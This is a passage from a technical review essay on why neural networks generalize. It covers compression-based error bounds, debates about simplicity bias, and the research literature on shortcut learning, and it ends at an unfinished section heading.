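1. Take a single model, chosen before anyone sees the data. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its training error is more than t below its true error is at most e^(−2nt²).
2. Give every possible model a weight P(h), also before seeing the data, so that the weights add up to at most one. Allow each model a probability δ · P(h) of breaking its bound. The chance that any model does so is then at most δ.
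3. Set e^(−2nt²) equal to δ · P(h) and solve for t. The result is √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ], so models with more weight get a tighter bound.
4. Let P(h) be 2^(−K_p(h)), which gives shorter programs more weight. The rule that no program begins another ensures that these weights add up to at most one.

Suppose a network compresses to 10,000 bits and has trained on 50,000 examples, and we want 95% confidence. Then K_p(h) · ln 2 is about 6,931 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Dividing their sum by 100,000 gives 0.069, and the square root of that is 0.26. If the network makes no training errors, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that it will classify at least about 74% of new examples correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

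| Compressed size of the model | Largest gap between training error and true error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 0.08 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.26 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 2.63 |

Above about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, the bound exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate, so at a million bits it is vacuous. The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained would take up about 53 million bits if each parameter were a 32-bit number, so someone would have to compress it more than 5,000-fold to bound the gap at 0.26.

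Compression on this scale is sometimes possible. Wilson cites work by Lotfi and colleagues (2022), who proved with at least 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. To compute such a bound, researchers train a network by any method, measure its training error and compress the network into as small a file as possible. The combined size of the file and the software that unpacks it is used as a measure of the network's complexity. If compression changes the network's outputs, the bound applies only to the compressed network.

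The bound also accounts for the random-label experiment. A random choice among ten labels takes about 3.3 bits to record, so 50,000 of them take about 166,000 bits. Goldblum and colleagues prove a version of the no-free-lunch theorem that implies a network is very unlikely to reproduce all these labels unless its own description is about that long. At that length the bound on the gap is 1.07, which guarantees nothing. So a network's compressed size can signal poor generalization even when its training error is low. Zhang and colleagues had proposed that any measure meant to explain generalization should differ between real and random labels. Wilson points out that compressed size does, and concludes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization."

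According to Wilson, a good learner combines a very flexible class of functions with a preference for simple ones, a combination that isn't specific to neural networks. He fits curves with a degree-15 polynomial, adding a penalty that is larger for higher powers of x. Because of the penalty, the fit is a straight line when the points lie on one, but it still includes higher powers when the points follow a complicated curve. On three problems of varying difficulty, the penalized polynomial did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized degree-15 polynomial, however many data points there were. A penalized polynomial of degree 150 can even fit pure noise perfectly, much as Inception fits random labels.

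He also argues that adding parameters to a network can strengthen its simplicity bias, because larger networks often compress to smaller files after training. If so, it is less surprising that larger networks generalize better. He writes that it is still an open question why they compress so well.

### What the bound takes for granted

Sterkenburg and colleagues know of these bounds but do not think they fill the gap. The proof works for any weights P(h) fixed in advance. Weights based on program length are one option, and they give a tight bound only if the models that fit the data happen to have short programs in the chosen language.

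A short description guarantees only that a model's training error is close to its true error. In the odd language described above, the random labeling of CIFAR-10 has a one-bit program, so with 50,000 examples the bound puts its true error within one percentage point of its training error. This is correct but useless, because its training error will be about 90%. For the true error to be low, a model with a short description must also fit the data, and no theorem guarantees that such a model exists.

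One of Goldblum and colleagues' own examples supports the philosophers here, because its error bound doesn't depend on whether the models are simple. In the example, an engineer tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and picks the best one. With equal weight on every model, the bound puts the chosen model's true error within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error, with 99% confidence.

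Still, the objection is stronger against a general theory than against a claim about one network. An engineer can test whether her trained network is compressible instead of assuming it. If the compressed file is small and the training error is low, the network will do well on new data from the same source, even if the world is complicated in other ways. She must choose the compression method without looking at the training data, or count the bits needed to specify that choice as part of the file size. Otherwise she could build the trained network into the method and store it in one bit.

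No one has yet explained why ordinary compression methods work so well on networks that fit real data. An explanation would have to cover the data as well as the networks.

### What specialists doubted about the Oxford experiments

The anonymous reviews of the 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues, which *Nature Communications* published, include two different doubts about simplicity as an explanation for generalization.

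One reviewer, who remained opposed to publication, called the main experiment's network of seven yes-or-no inputs "extremely unrealistic", considered the image results too weak to support the general claim, and suggested that the title mention only the small networks. Mingard and colleagues compared their approach to the Ising model, a simplified model of magnetism that physicists use because it keeps the essential behavior. They also added an experiment with 128 yes-or-no inputs. A standard network again generalized on simple targets and failed on complex ones, while networks with slightly larger initial weights didn't generalize at all. This makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to seven inputs, but the data are still artificial.

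Another reviewer doubted that the basic puzzle was still unsolved. Infinitely wide networks are equivalent to kernel methods, an older family of learning algorithms that theorists understand well. A kernel method builds every function from a fixed set of patterns, some of which it learns from far fewer examples than others. It generalizes well when it can build the target function from a few of the easily learned patterns. Theorists call this task-model alignment and can use it to calculate the expected error on a given task.

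Mingard and colleagues replied that such a calculation gives the size of the error but doesn't explain why real tasks align with the network's easy patterns. They had looked for a general reason but not found one. Their theory is meant to provide one for yes-or-no functions, by comparing the function a network finds with all the functions it could have found. The reviewer accepted this and recommended publication, as did a third reviewer, who had been favorable from the start.

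The reply is fair, but it also applies to task-model alignment. That theory in effect measures simplicity in terms of the network's own patterns, which removes the arbitrary choice of a programming language. It still doesn't explain why the data should be simple in those terms, and neither does the prior over functions.

### Why simple models fit real data

Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that both data and networks tend toward short descriptions. They used trained networks to compress the labels of several datasets, counting the bits needed to store the network and correct its mistakes. For CIFAR-10 and most of the others, the total was far smaller than the number of bits needed to list the labels directly. This shows that real labels don't resemble random ones, without relying on the networks' performance on test data.

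They also trained a convolutional network on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turning each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. The columns have no spatial arrangement, so the network's design for images should not have helped. It still performed well, and the Kolmogorov bound came close to its measured test error.

Language models seem to have a similar bias. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas and measured how likely GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was to produce each one. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence got longer. Versions of the smaller GPT-2 with random parameters also favored repetitive sequences, at least among binary sequences ten symbols long, so training on text, which contains many regular sequences, may not be the only source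 of the bias.

These results suggest a match, and Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three possible reasons for it. One is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find this too strong an assumption to make about everything networks learn. They add that if the success of machine learning is the evidence that the world is simple, the world's simplicity can't also explain that success.

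Datasets may also be simple because people make them that way. The people who build an image dataset choose its classes, pictures and labels, and these choices may leave patterns that are easy to find. This would explain why networks do well on standard benchmarks without any claim about the universe. The explanation works less well for language models, which train on huge amounts of text that nobody wrote for the purpose. Even with pictures, the network receives only raw color values and has to find the patterns itself.

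The third possibility is that the match holds in some domains and not in others. Sterkenburg and colleagues' main example is a 2025 paper by the philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward, *DNNs, dataset statistics, and correlation functions*. They argue that real photographs have specific statistical properties. Groups of pixels depend on one another in ways that don't show up in pairs of pixels, and some of these statistics follow power laws, keeping the same form at different scales. Batterman and Woodward think deep networks succeed on photographs because the networks are good at finding this kind of structure, which other kinds of data may also have.

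This last account is the easiest to test, but it leaves researchers to work out which bias suits each domain and why, and the answer might not be simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that Batterman and Woodward would describe the structure they identify in terms of simplicity. If the account is right, a strong simplicity bias should hurt performance on some tasks.

### Tasks where a weaker bias works better

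Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for such tasks by changing the activation function, the rule that determines each unit's output from its input. Earlier work had found that the standard choice, ReLU, is an important source of simplicity bias. They used a computer search to find an alternative that generalizes well on a given dataset.

They represented the activation function as a line through about 50 adjustable points, so it could be smooth, jagged or repetitive. They repeatedly trained a network with the function held fixed, measured its error on held-out data, and adjusted the function to reduce that error, using new initial weights and a new split of the data each time. To measure a trained network's complexity, they moved in a straight line from one training example to another and added up the sizes of all the changes in its output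 along the way. The total is low if the output rises steadily and high if it keeps jumping up and down.

On four standard image-classification datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the search barely improved on ReLU. Starting from ReLU, it produced a slightly smoother version that closely resembles the widely used GeLU. Starting from zero, it produced a wave-like function that worked about as well as ReLU.

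Teney and colleagues got different results when they changed the form of the answer. A network normally classifies a digit by giving ten scores, one for each class. They instead trained networks to output the digit as a single number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. Accuracy fell, although the pictures and the correct answers were the same. The learned activation functions now gave a clear improvement, and more complex networks tended to be more accurate. Ordinary classification showed no such correlation. The experiment is also a practical case of language dependence, because the same task called for a more complex function when the answers were encoded differently.

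They found a similar pattern in 16 tabular datasets. Standard networks usually do worse on tabular data than decision trees, which classify by applying a series of tests to the column values. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can abruptly change the right answer, and ReLU networks have trouble learning these abrupt changes. Learned activation functions closed the gap with trees. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and simple functions were still best on some.

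The search gives its networks extra tuning that the ReLU networks don't get, which could account for some of the improvement. But the same extra tuning hardly helped on image classification. A more serious limitation is that the search changes more than complexity. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions had different accuracies at the same measured complexity.

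Goldblum and colleagues' finding that simplicity explains how networks generalize on tabular data is compatible with Teney and colleagues' results. Goldblum and colleagues asked why networks generalize at all, while Teney and colleagues asked which network does best. A preference for simple functions can account for most of the improvement from guessing to a good classifier and still be too strong for the best results.

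Even within image classification, the best strength of the bias seems to vary. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with text. They replaced ReLU with a smoother function in versions of CLIP built on ResNets, a type of convolutional network, then trained the models further on CIFAR-10 and tested them in several ways. The table gives the accuracy of one version, ResNet-50, with smoother functions toward the right.

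| Test | Ordinary ReLU | Slightly smoother | Smoother | Smoothest shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 96.01% | 96.23% | 96.36% | 96.69% |
| CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar pictures | 90.20% | 90.90% | 91.35% | 92.30% |
| Pictures with noise, blur and similar damage | 79.70% | 79.45% | 81.25% | 78.63% |
| Pictures altered to fool the network (PGD attack) | 41.21% | 40.68% | 28.07% | 26.59% |

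More smoothing helped on ordinary and newly collected pictures, and a moderate amount helped on damaged ones. But smoothing seriously hurt performance on pictures that an attacker had changed slightly to cause mistakes. The best setting also depended on the network. On wildlife photographs from camera traps, the ResNets did better with some smoothing. A vision transformer, which already had a stronger simplicity bias by Chang and colleagues' measure, did better when that bias was weakened.

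Most of the gains are only one or two percentage points, so some could be due to chance differences between training runs. The loss of accuracy under attack is much larger. The vision transformer shows the same trend, since weakening its bias raised its accuracy under the PGD attack from 21.72% to 32.54%.

It is less certain that simplicity is the cause. Chang and colleagues call a model simpler when it responds more to gradual changes across a picture and less to fine detail. By that measure, smoothing made ResNet-50 steadily simpler, with the ratio of the two responses rising from 1.59 to 2.42. When they adapted Teney and colleagues' measure to the same models, it stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. They argue that the older measure misses the change because the response to gradual changes dominates it. That may be right, but whether these networks became simpler still depends on which of two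 reasonable measures is used.

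## The case that the same bias causes shortcut learning

A preference for simple functions helps a network ignore noise, because fitting noise takes a complicated function. But the rule the designers wanted may be complicated too. If a simpler rule fits nearly all the training data, the same preference can lead the network to learn that shortcut instead. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, a network can tell waterbirds from landbirds in about 95% of the training pictures by looking only at the background. The few waterbirds on land are exceptions to this simple rule, as mislabeled pictures would be, so on this view the preference for simplicity discourages the network from fitting either.

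### Pictures that join a digit to a vehicle

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) were the first to develop this argument in full, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They call a feature simple if a few straight cuts are enough to classify the data with it. If one class has positive values and the other negative, one cut is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, it takes four. They built datasets with 50 features, each of which could classify every example on its own. One feature needed a single cut, and the other 49 needed four each.

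To find out which features a trained network relied on, the researchers scrambled some features by giving each test example the values from another example chosen at random. Scrambling the one-cut feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all 49 others changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. The results held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. When they removed the one-cut feature from the data, the same networks learned the harder features and classified perfectly.

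They then ran the same test on images. Each image joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 picture, with 0s paired with cars in one class and 1s paired with trucks in the other. Four standard image networks, trained on 50,000 of these images, classified them perfectly. Their score stayed at a perfect 1.00 when the researchers scrambled the vehicles, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.53, where 0.50 is chance, when they scrambled the digits. Other digits and vehicles gave similar results. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

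Ignoring the vehicles does not reduce accuracy as long as the digits remain reliable. In another experiment, the simple feature carried no information about the label in 10% of examples, so a network that used it alone could be right at most 95% of the time. The other 49 features now needed six cuts each but still predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on 40,000 examples relied on the one-cut feature anyway and had a test accuracy of 94% to 95%, even with the best of 180 combinations of training settings. Without that feature in the data, they reached about 100%. The bias therefore reduced accuracy even without a distribution shift.

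The preference can be overcome. When Shah and colleagues started training from a network that already used the harder features, training reduced its reliance on them but did not always eliminate it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same images of digits and vehicles and reports a method for finding networks that do use features of the vehicles.

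### Whether toy data can explain real failures

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) suggested that this bias explains why networks fail after distribution shifts and why tiny, deliberate changes to a picture can fool them. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper, but in the published reviews, one reviewer objected that it overused the word "explains", since most of its data were toy data. Another pointed out that, by the no-free-lunch theorems, someone can always construct a dataset on which a learner with a simplicity bias fails. That reviewer also asked whether digits are really simpler than vehicles, and wanted the paper to distinguish simple features from simple functions.

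These objections are fair, because the experiments show that networks can ignore useful features they are able to learn, but not how often this causes failures in practice. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) partly answered them in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* by testing for a similar bias on real datasets. They call a network biased toward simplicity if its predictions depend on only a few directions in its input, even though the rest of the input would also be enough to classify well. On Waterbirds, they found three such directions. Replacing everything else in the input with values from another picture changed 6.8% of the predictions, while replacing the part along those three directions changed 36%. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer learns to use only a one-cut feature, no matter how many harder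 features would also work.

### Predictivity and availability

The number of cuts can't be the whole explanation, because networks also favor some one-cut features over others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how reliably a feature indicates the label (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it from the input (its availability).

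They generated data from two hidden numbers, a core feature whose sign gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was at most equally reliable. They encoded both numbers in a 100-number input, multiplying each by a factor that controlled its availability. The best possible classifier would use both features to some extent, so they measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier would.

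When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its factor was 64 times as large as the core feature's, deeper networks relied on the shortcut more than shallow ones did. Networks without nonlinear units showed relatively little bias.

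The same thing happened with pictures of a colored circle and a colored square, where color carried the information and size determined availability. A ResNet relied too much on the larger shape even when the smaller one was more predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a picture than the object does, which may be why they so often become shortcuts. On Waterbirds, networks got better at classifying birds in unusual surroundings when either patches of the background or the background's color were removed.

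Hermann and colleagues explain the effect of nonlinear units with a theory that treats a very wide network as a combination of fixed patterns. For their data, a linear network has only one such pattern, a weighted sum of the inputs. They prove that its predictions are then equally sensitive to small changes in the availability of either feature. ReLU units add a second pattern that contains a squared term, and the two sensitivities now differ by a positive number times

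a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

Here a₁ and a₂ are the availabilities of the two features, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their predictivities. The network is biased toward the feature with the larger product of a and μ, so it favors a shortcut that is right 85% of the time over a core feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as available. The formula predicts the direction of the bias more reliably than its size, because the proof uses several approximations and the difference first appears in the ninth derivative.

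### A shortcut that adds no information

In these experiments, the shortcut carried some information that the core feature lacked, so the networks' heavy reliance on it could be explained as a sensible response to the data, taken too far. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a task where this explanation doesn't apply, because the intended feature determines the label perfectly and the shortcut adds no information once a model uses that feature.

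Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and 300 input numbers:

- The first number is the shortcut. It matches the sign of the label 90% of the time, and its size is always 10.
- The second is the intended feature, which always equals the label.
- The other 298 are random noise.

A model could classify every example correctly by copying the second number. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples in the standard way, then tested it on data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. The model classified all the training examples correctly, and its final training loss was around one billionth, so training had not stalled. But it classified fewer than 40% of the test examples correctly, with accuracy of about 90% where the shortcut was right and about 30% where it was wrong.

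### Why a large margin can favor the shortcut

Puli and colleagues trace this failure to the standard loss function for classification, called cross-entropy. An example's margin is its label multiplied by the model's output, so the margin is positive when the model is right and larger when it is more confident. The loss on an example is

log(1 + e^(−margin))

This loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the margins even after the model classifies every training example correctly. In a linear model like this one, the direction of the weights approaches that of the max-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that still gives every example a margin of at least 1.

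To see why this solution can favor the shortcut, suppose there are 2,000 training examples and 1,000 noise inputs, and the shortcut is wrong in only 10 examples.

1. A model that uses only the intended feature needs a weight of 1 on it to give every example a margin of 1. The sum of squared weights is 1.
2. Because the shortcut is 10 times as large, a weight of 0.1 on it gives the same margin on 1,990 examples. The sum of squares is only 0.01, but the 10 exceptions have a margin of −1.
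3. The model can correct the exceptions by memorizing their noise. Adding 0.002 times an exception's noise to the weights, with the sign of its label, raises its margin by about 2, because the squares of its 1,000 noise values add up to about 1,000. Other examples have unrelated noise, so their margins change much less.
4. Each correction adds about 0.004 to the sum of squares. With all 10, the total is about 0.05, compared with 1 for the intended feature. Chance overlaps between the noise of different examples raise this total, but it stays well below 1.

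So the shortcut plus some memorized noise needs smaller weights than the correct rule. But memorized noise doesn't help on new examples, so the model gets most new exceptions wrong. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the intended feature if the shortcut is large enough, there are enough noise inputs, and the exceptions are a small enough share of the data. The result doesn't require overparameterization.

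### Changing the loss on the same data

A model that uses only the intended feature has the same margin on every example, while one that relies on the shortcut has larger margins where the shortcut is right. Puli and colleagues therefore designed loss functions that penalize margins above a certain size instead of rewarding them. One of these, which other researchers had already proposed for a different reason, adds a penalty proportional to the square of the model's output. Puli and colleagues prove that when there are more examples than input variables, a linear model with equal margins on all the training examples must depend on the intended feature alone. In an experiment on the same 1,000 examples, one of the new losses raised test accuracy to nearly 100%.

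They also tried four such losses on real data. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and shortcut on which a model is least accurate. For the columns marked "tuned with groups", the researchers chose training settings using validation data that recorded the shortcut. For the other columns, they used only the labels.

| Task and shortcut | Standard loss, tuned with groups | New losses, tuned with groups | Standard loss, labels only | New losses, labels only |
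|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair color in CelebA, a set of celebrity photos; gender | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Bird type in Waterbirds; background | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| Toxic comments in CivilComments; mentions of demographic groups | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Each figure averages only two training runs, but all four losses beat the standard one in every comparison. They only reduced the problem, since models trained with them still misclassified at least 17% of the worst group on every task. Waterbirds also only approximately meets the assumption of a perfect intended feature, because some of its species are mislabeled.

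This is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the view that the data alone cause shortcut learning. The data were the same under both losses and already contained a perfect feature, but the models relied on the shortcut to different degrees. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut. Still, Puli and colleagues' theorem applies only when exceptions make up less than a tenth of the training set, so the data matter too. Their result shows that the training method can be a cause, and that changing the data isn't the only remedy.

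*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) proves that shortcuts can dominate a linear network even when the loss controls the margin, so the bias toward large margins may not be the only fault in the training method. In the paper's model, the data form clusters, and a feature's influence grows with its cluster's share of the examples. Suppose two clusters have centers the same distance from zero, one with 45% of the examples and the other with 5%. If the examples are widely scattered around these centers, the larger cluster's feature can have more than six times the influence of the smaller's. If they are tightly packed, the two features have nearly equal influence. Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks have little bias is therefore specific to the kind of data they studied.

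### Why the network doesn't learn the better feature later

Puli and colleagues do not regard their result as a case of simplicity bias. Their two features each need only one cut, so they are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' definition. Puli and colleagues add that simplicity bias describes what networks learn early in training, but does not explain why networks fail to learn a more predictive feature later.

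LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, offer a possible explanation. In their task, the correct label depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, but a third input, the shortcut, usually gives the answer directly. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once the network gives most examples the right label with a large margin, those examples contribute little to the gradient, and the network almost stops learning the intended rule. If examples where the shortcut fails are rare enough, accuracy on them falls toward zero, even with enough data to learn the intended rule if there were no shortcut. If these exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the intended rule but also keeps the shortcut.

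Image networks also seem to lose useful features. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) compared networks trained with and without a shortcut in the data. With the shortcut, the early layers mainly learned it, while the later layers mainly lost features that would have been useful for classifying data without it.

### Whether this is the simplicity that explains generalization

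The studies use "simple" in several ways, and some don't use the word in their own explanations. Louis and colleagues, Goldblum and colleagues, and Wilson explain generalization using the length of a function's description as their measure of simplicity.

| Study | What favors the shortcut | How this relates to description length |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Fewer straight cuts | Fewer cuts take fewer bits to describe, but memorized exceptions can take far more |
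| Morwani and colleagues | Dependence on few directions in the input | Often shorter, but a function of one direction can still be complicated |
| Hermann and colleagues | A larger or more easily extracted signal | Making a signal larger barely changes the description |
| Puli and colleagues | Large margins from small weights | The shortcut solution is longer, because it includes memorized noise |
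| LaBonte and Muthukumar | A linear rule that the network learns first | Slightly shorter, but the proof depends on learning speed |

Recent work often uses "simplicity bias" to mean that networks learn some features earlier than others. For example, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses the term for the observation that networks learn shortcuts faster than the intended features. A network can learn a feature quickly just because the feature is large, as in Puli and colleagues' task, where the shortcut was 10 times the size of the intended feature.

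A strict preference for short descriptions would have avoided some of these shortcuts. In Puli and colleagues' task, "copy the second number" is a much shorter rule than one that also includes 298 weights adjusted to memorize noise. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with the unreliable feature, that feature gave no information about some 4,000 of the 40,000 training labels, so a description based on it must list those labels separately, at about one bit each. A rule based on the harder feature needs six cuts instead of one, which adds about 100 bits at 20 bits per cut, but it gets every label right. The model and labels together therefore have a shorter description with the harder feature.

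In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) predict that a network will switch from a shortcut to a more complex feature once it has enough data for that feature's better predictions to outweigh its longer description. They find this pattern on a partly synthetic benchmark. Shah and colleagues' networks, however, did not switch even with 40,000 examples. This is compatible with the Oxford group's theory, which allows some simple functions, perhaps including those with alternating bands, to be rare. But in that case, knowing that a rule has a short description isn't enough to predict whether a network will learn it.

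Experiments that change the training method also suggest that a network can have one kind of simplicity without the other. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that training with larger steps makes networks less reliant on shortcuts and easier to compress. If compressibility is a fair measure of description length, the simpler networks relied less on shortcuts. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimizer that learns different features at more equal rates, on images of digits with an added pixel that serves as a shortcut. Stochastic gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because it favored the digit, and worse when the pixel was bright.

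The case that one bias causes both generalization and shortcut learning is stronger if simplicity means closeness to the patterns a network learns most easily, as in the theory of task-model alignment. Lim and colleagues found that on datasets such as Waterbirds, the shortcuts align with these patterns more than the intended features do, even though the shortcuts predict the labels less well. By this measure, the bias that helps a network learn from a modest number of examples also makes it learn the background before it learns the bird.

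## The case that shortcuts come from the training data

Suppose every waterbird in a training set appeared over water and every landbird over land. A network could label all the pictures correctly by looking at either the birds or the backgrounds, and nothing in the pictures would favor one rule. Someone who wanted to classify backgrounds could use the same training set, and a learner that always preferred birds would learn the wrong rule for them.

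The argument for blaming shortcuts on the data is that when a simple rule fits the training data as well as the intended rule, choosing the simple one is sound inference. The error is in the dataset, which doesn't distinguish the two rules. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) hold a version of this view in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, writing that when a network memorizes a small dataset or relies on a shortcut in it, "this is not a failure of the learner".

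Real datasets usually contain some exceptions to the shortcut, such as the few images of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset, and these are evidence for the intended rule. The claim is therefore incomplete without a way to weigh a few exceptions against the simplicity of the shortcut.

### Counting the bits

Marty and colleagues use a method from data compression called two-part description length. Imagine that two people have the same training pictures but only one of them, the sender, has the labels. The sender could transmit every label separately. It is often cheaper to transmit a rule that predicts the labels, followed by whatever corrections the receiver needs. The total number of bits is

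L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

Here L(p) is the description length of the rule p, and the sum runs over the N training examples. The number of bits needed to encode a label y depends on the probability the rule assigns to it. A label with probability 1/2 takes one bit, a label with probability 1/4 takes two, and a label with probability close to 1 takes almost none.

Part of the second cost comes from noise in the labels that no rule could predict. Every rule pays the same amount for this noise, so it drops out of the comparison. On average, what remains is

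cost = model bits + N × excess bits per example

The sender pays for the model once but pays the excess again for every example. With little data, the cheapest choice is therefore a short rule, even if it makes some mistakes. With enough data, a longer rule that predicts better becomes cheaper. Setting the costs of the two rules equal gives the number of examples at which the preference changes:

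N* = (extra model bits of the intended rule) / (bits it saves per example)

Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut and saves 0.25 bits per example. Then N* is 1,000 / 0.25, or 4,000 examples. A perfect rule saves 0.25 bits per example over a shortcut that is right about 96% of the time. The table shows how N* changes as the shortcut becomes more reliable.

| Accuracy of the shortcut in training | Saving per example | Examples needed (N*) | Exceptions among them |
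|---|---|---|---|
| 95.8% | 0.25 bits | 4,000 | about 170 |
| 98.7% | 0.1 bits | 10,000 | about 130 |
| 99.91% | 0.01 bits | 100,000 | about 90 |
| 100% | 0 | no number is enough | none |

The number of examples rises 25-fold over the first three rows, but the number of exceptions falls by about half. The number of exceptions in the dataset matters most, and a large dataset can contain many even if they are rare.

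In Waterbirds, a shortcut based on the background is right 95% of the time, which leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty per label. Over 4,795 training pictures, a perfect bird classifier would save at most about 1,400 bits. By this measure, a network should classify by bird only if telling waterbirds from landbirds takes at most 1,400 more bits to describe than telling water from land. That is less than 200 bytes, which seems very little for a network that starts with no knowledge of birds.

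If the shortcut is always right, the saving is zero and N* is infinite. A million more pictures of waterbirds over water and landbirds over land would leave the gap between the two rules unchanged. The designers would need a different kind of data. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, describe a similar problem in language models, which can mistake a correlation for a cause and still answer a question correctly. A training method that rewards only the final answer gives this mistake the same reward as sound reasoning. Chang and Geng prove that if a hidden common cause links two variables, a reward based on those two variables alone gives a learner no reason to reject the idea that one causes the other. Changing one variable and observing the other would provide the missing evidence.

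### Testing the formula on colored digits

The formula describes an ideal compressor. To find out whether networks behave like one, Marty and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST, a standard test for shortcuts. The network sees a handwritten digit and must say whether it is below 5. Each picture has three features that can help:

- The shape of the digit determines the label, apart from any noise the researchers add.
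- The digit is red or green. In one environment, green goes with low digits and red with high ones, and in the other environment the colors are reversed.
- A watermark in the last column of pixels identifies the environment. Each environment has its own set of up to 100 random patterns, so a network must memorize the patterns to use this feature.

To apply the formula, the researchers also needed the description length of each rule, which they estimated with prequential coding. They trained a network on a few examples, measured its loss on the next batch of labels, added that batch to the training set and trained a new network from scratch. They repeated this with larger and larger batches. The description length is the sum of these losses, minus the final network's loss on the same labels. A rule that a network learns from few examples therefore counts as simple. To measure one feature at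 a time, they shuffled the others so that only that feature carried any information.

In their first scenario, the digit's shape always gave the right label, the color gave it 75% of the time, and there was no watermark. Networks trained on small datasets relied on color, and networks trained on larger ones relied on shape. The researchers detected the change by scrambling features in the test pictures, as Shah and colleagues had done. When they made the color less reliable, networks needed less data to switch to shape, as the formula predicts.

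In the second scenario, more data had the opposite effect. The two environments were equally common, so color alone was useless, and the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right only 85% of the time. They chose each digit's color after flipping the labels, so a network that recognized the environment from the watermark could use the color to predict the label without error. This required memorizing 100 watermark patterns, 50 for each environment. Networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data, and on the watermark and color with more. The rule based on watermark and color predicts the training labels better but would fail in an environment with new watermarks.

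So robustness can suffer from too much data as well as too little. In the worked example, the intended rule began to give the shortest total description at 4,000 examples. A third rule that took another 6,000 bits to describe and saved another 0.1 bits per example would replace it at 60,000. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data can act as a form of regularization, because such rules then don't save enough bits to make up for their added length.

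They repeated the comparison with different levels of noise and different numbers of watermarks. The predicted and measured switching points had a correlation of 0.976, and most predictions were close to the measured values. The real networks switched more gradually than the ideal compressor, which drops one feature entirely when it adopts another. Near the switching point, a network could use both features to some extent.

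This is good evidence that the formula captures how much data a network needs before it switches rules, but weaker evidence that the network's choice of rule is sound. The researchers measured each feature's simplicity by how quickly the same kind of network learned it. They measured the features separately and then predicted what would happen when the features competed, so the prediction isn't circular. But the measured description lengths already include any peculiarity in what this kind of network learns easily. The experiment also used very small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because prequential coding requires many training runs.

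### Moving the coin

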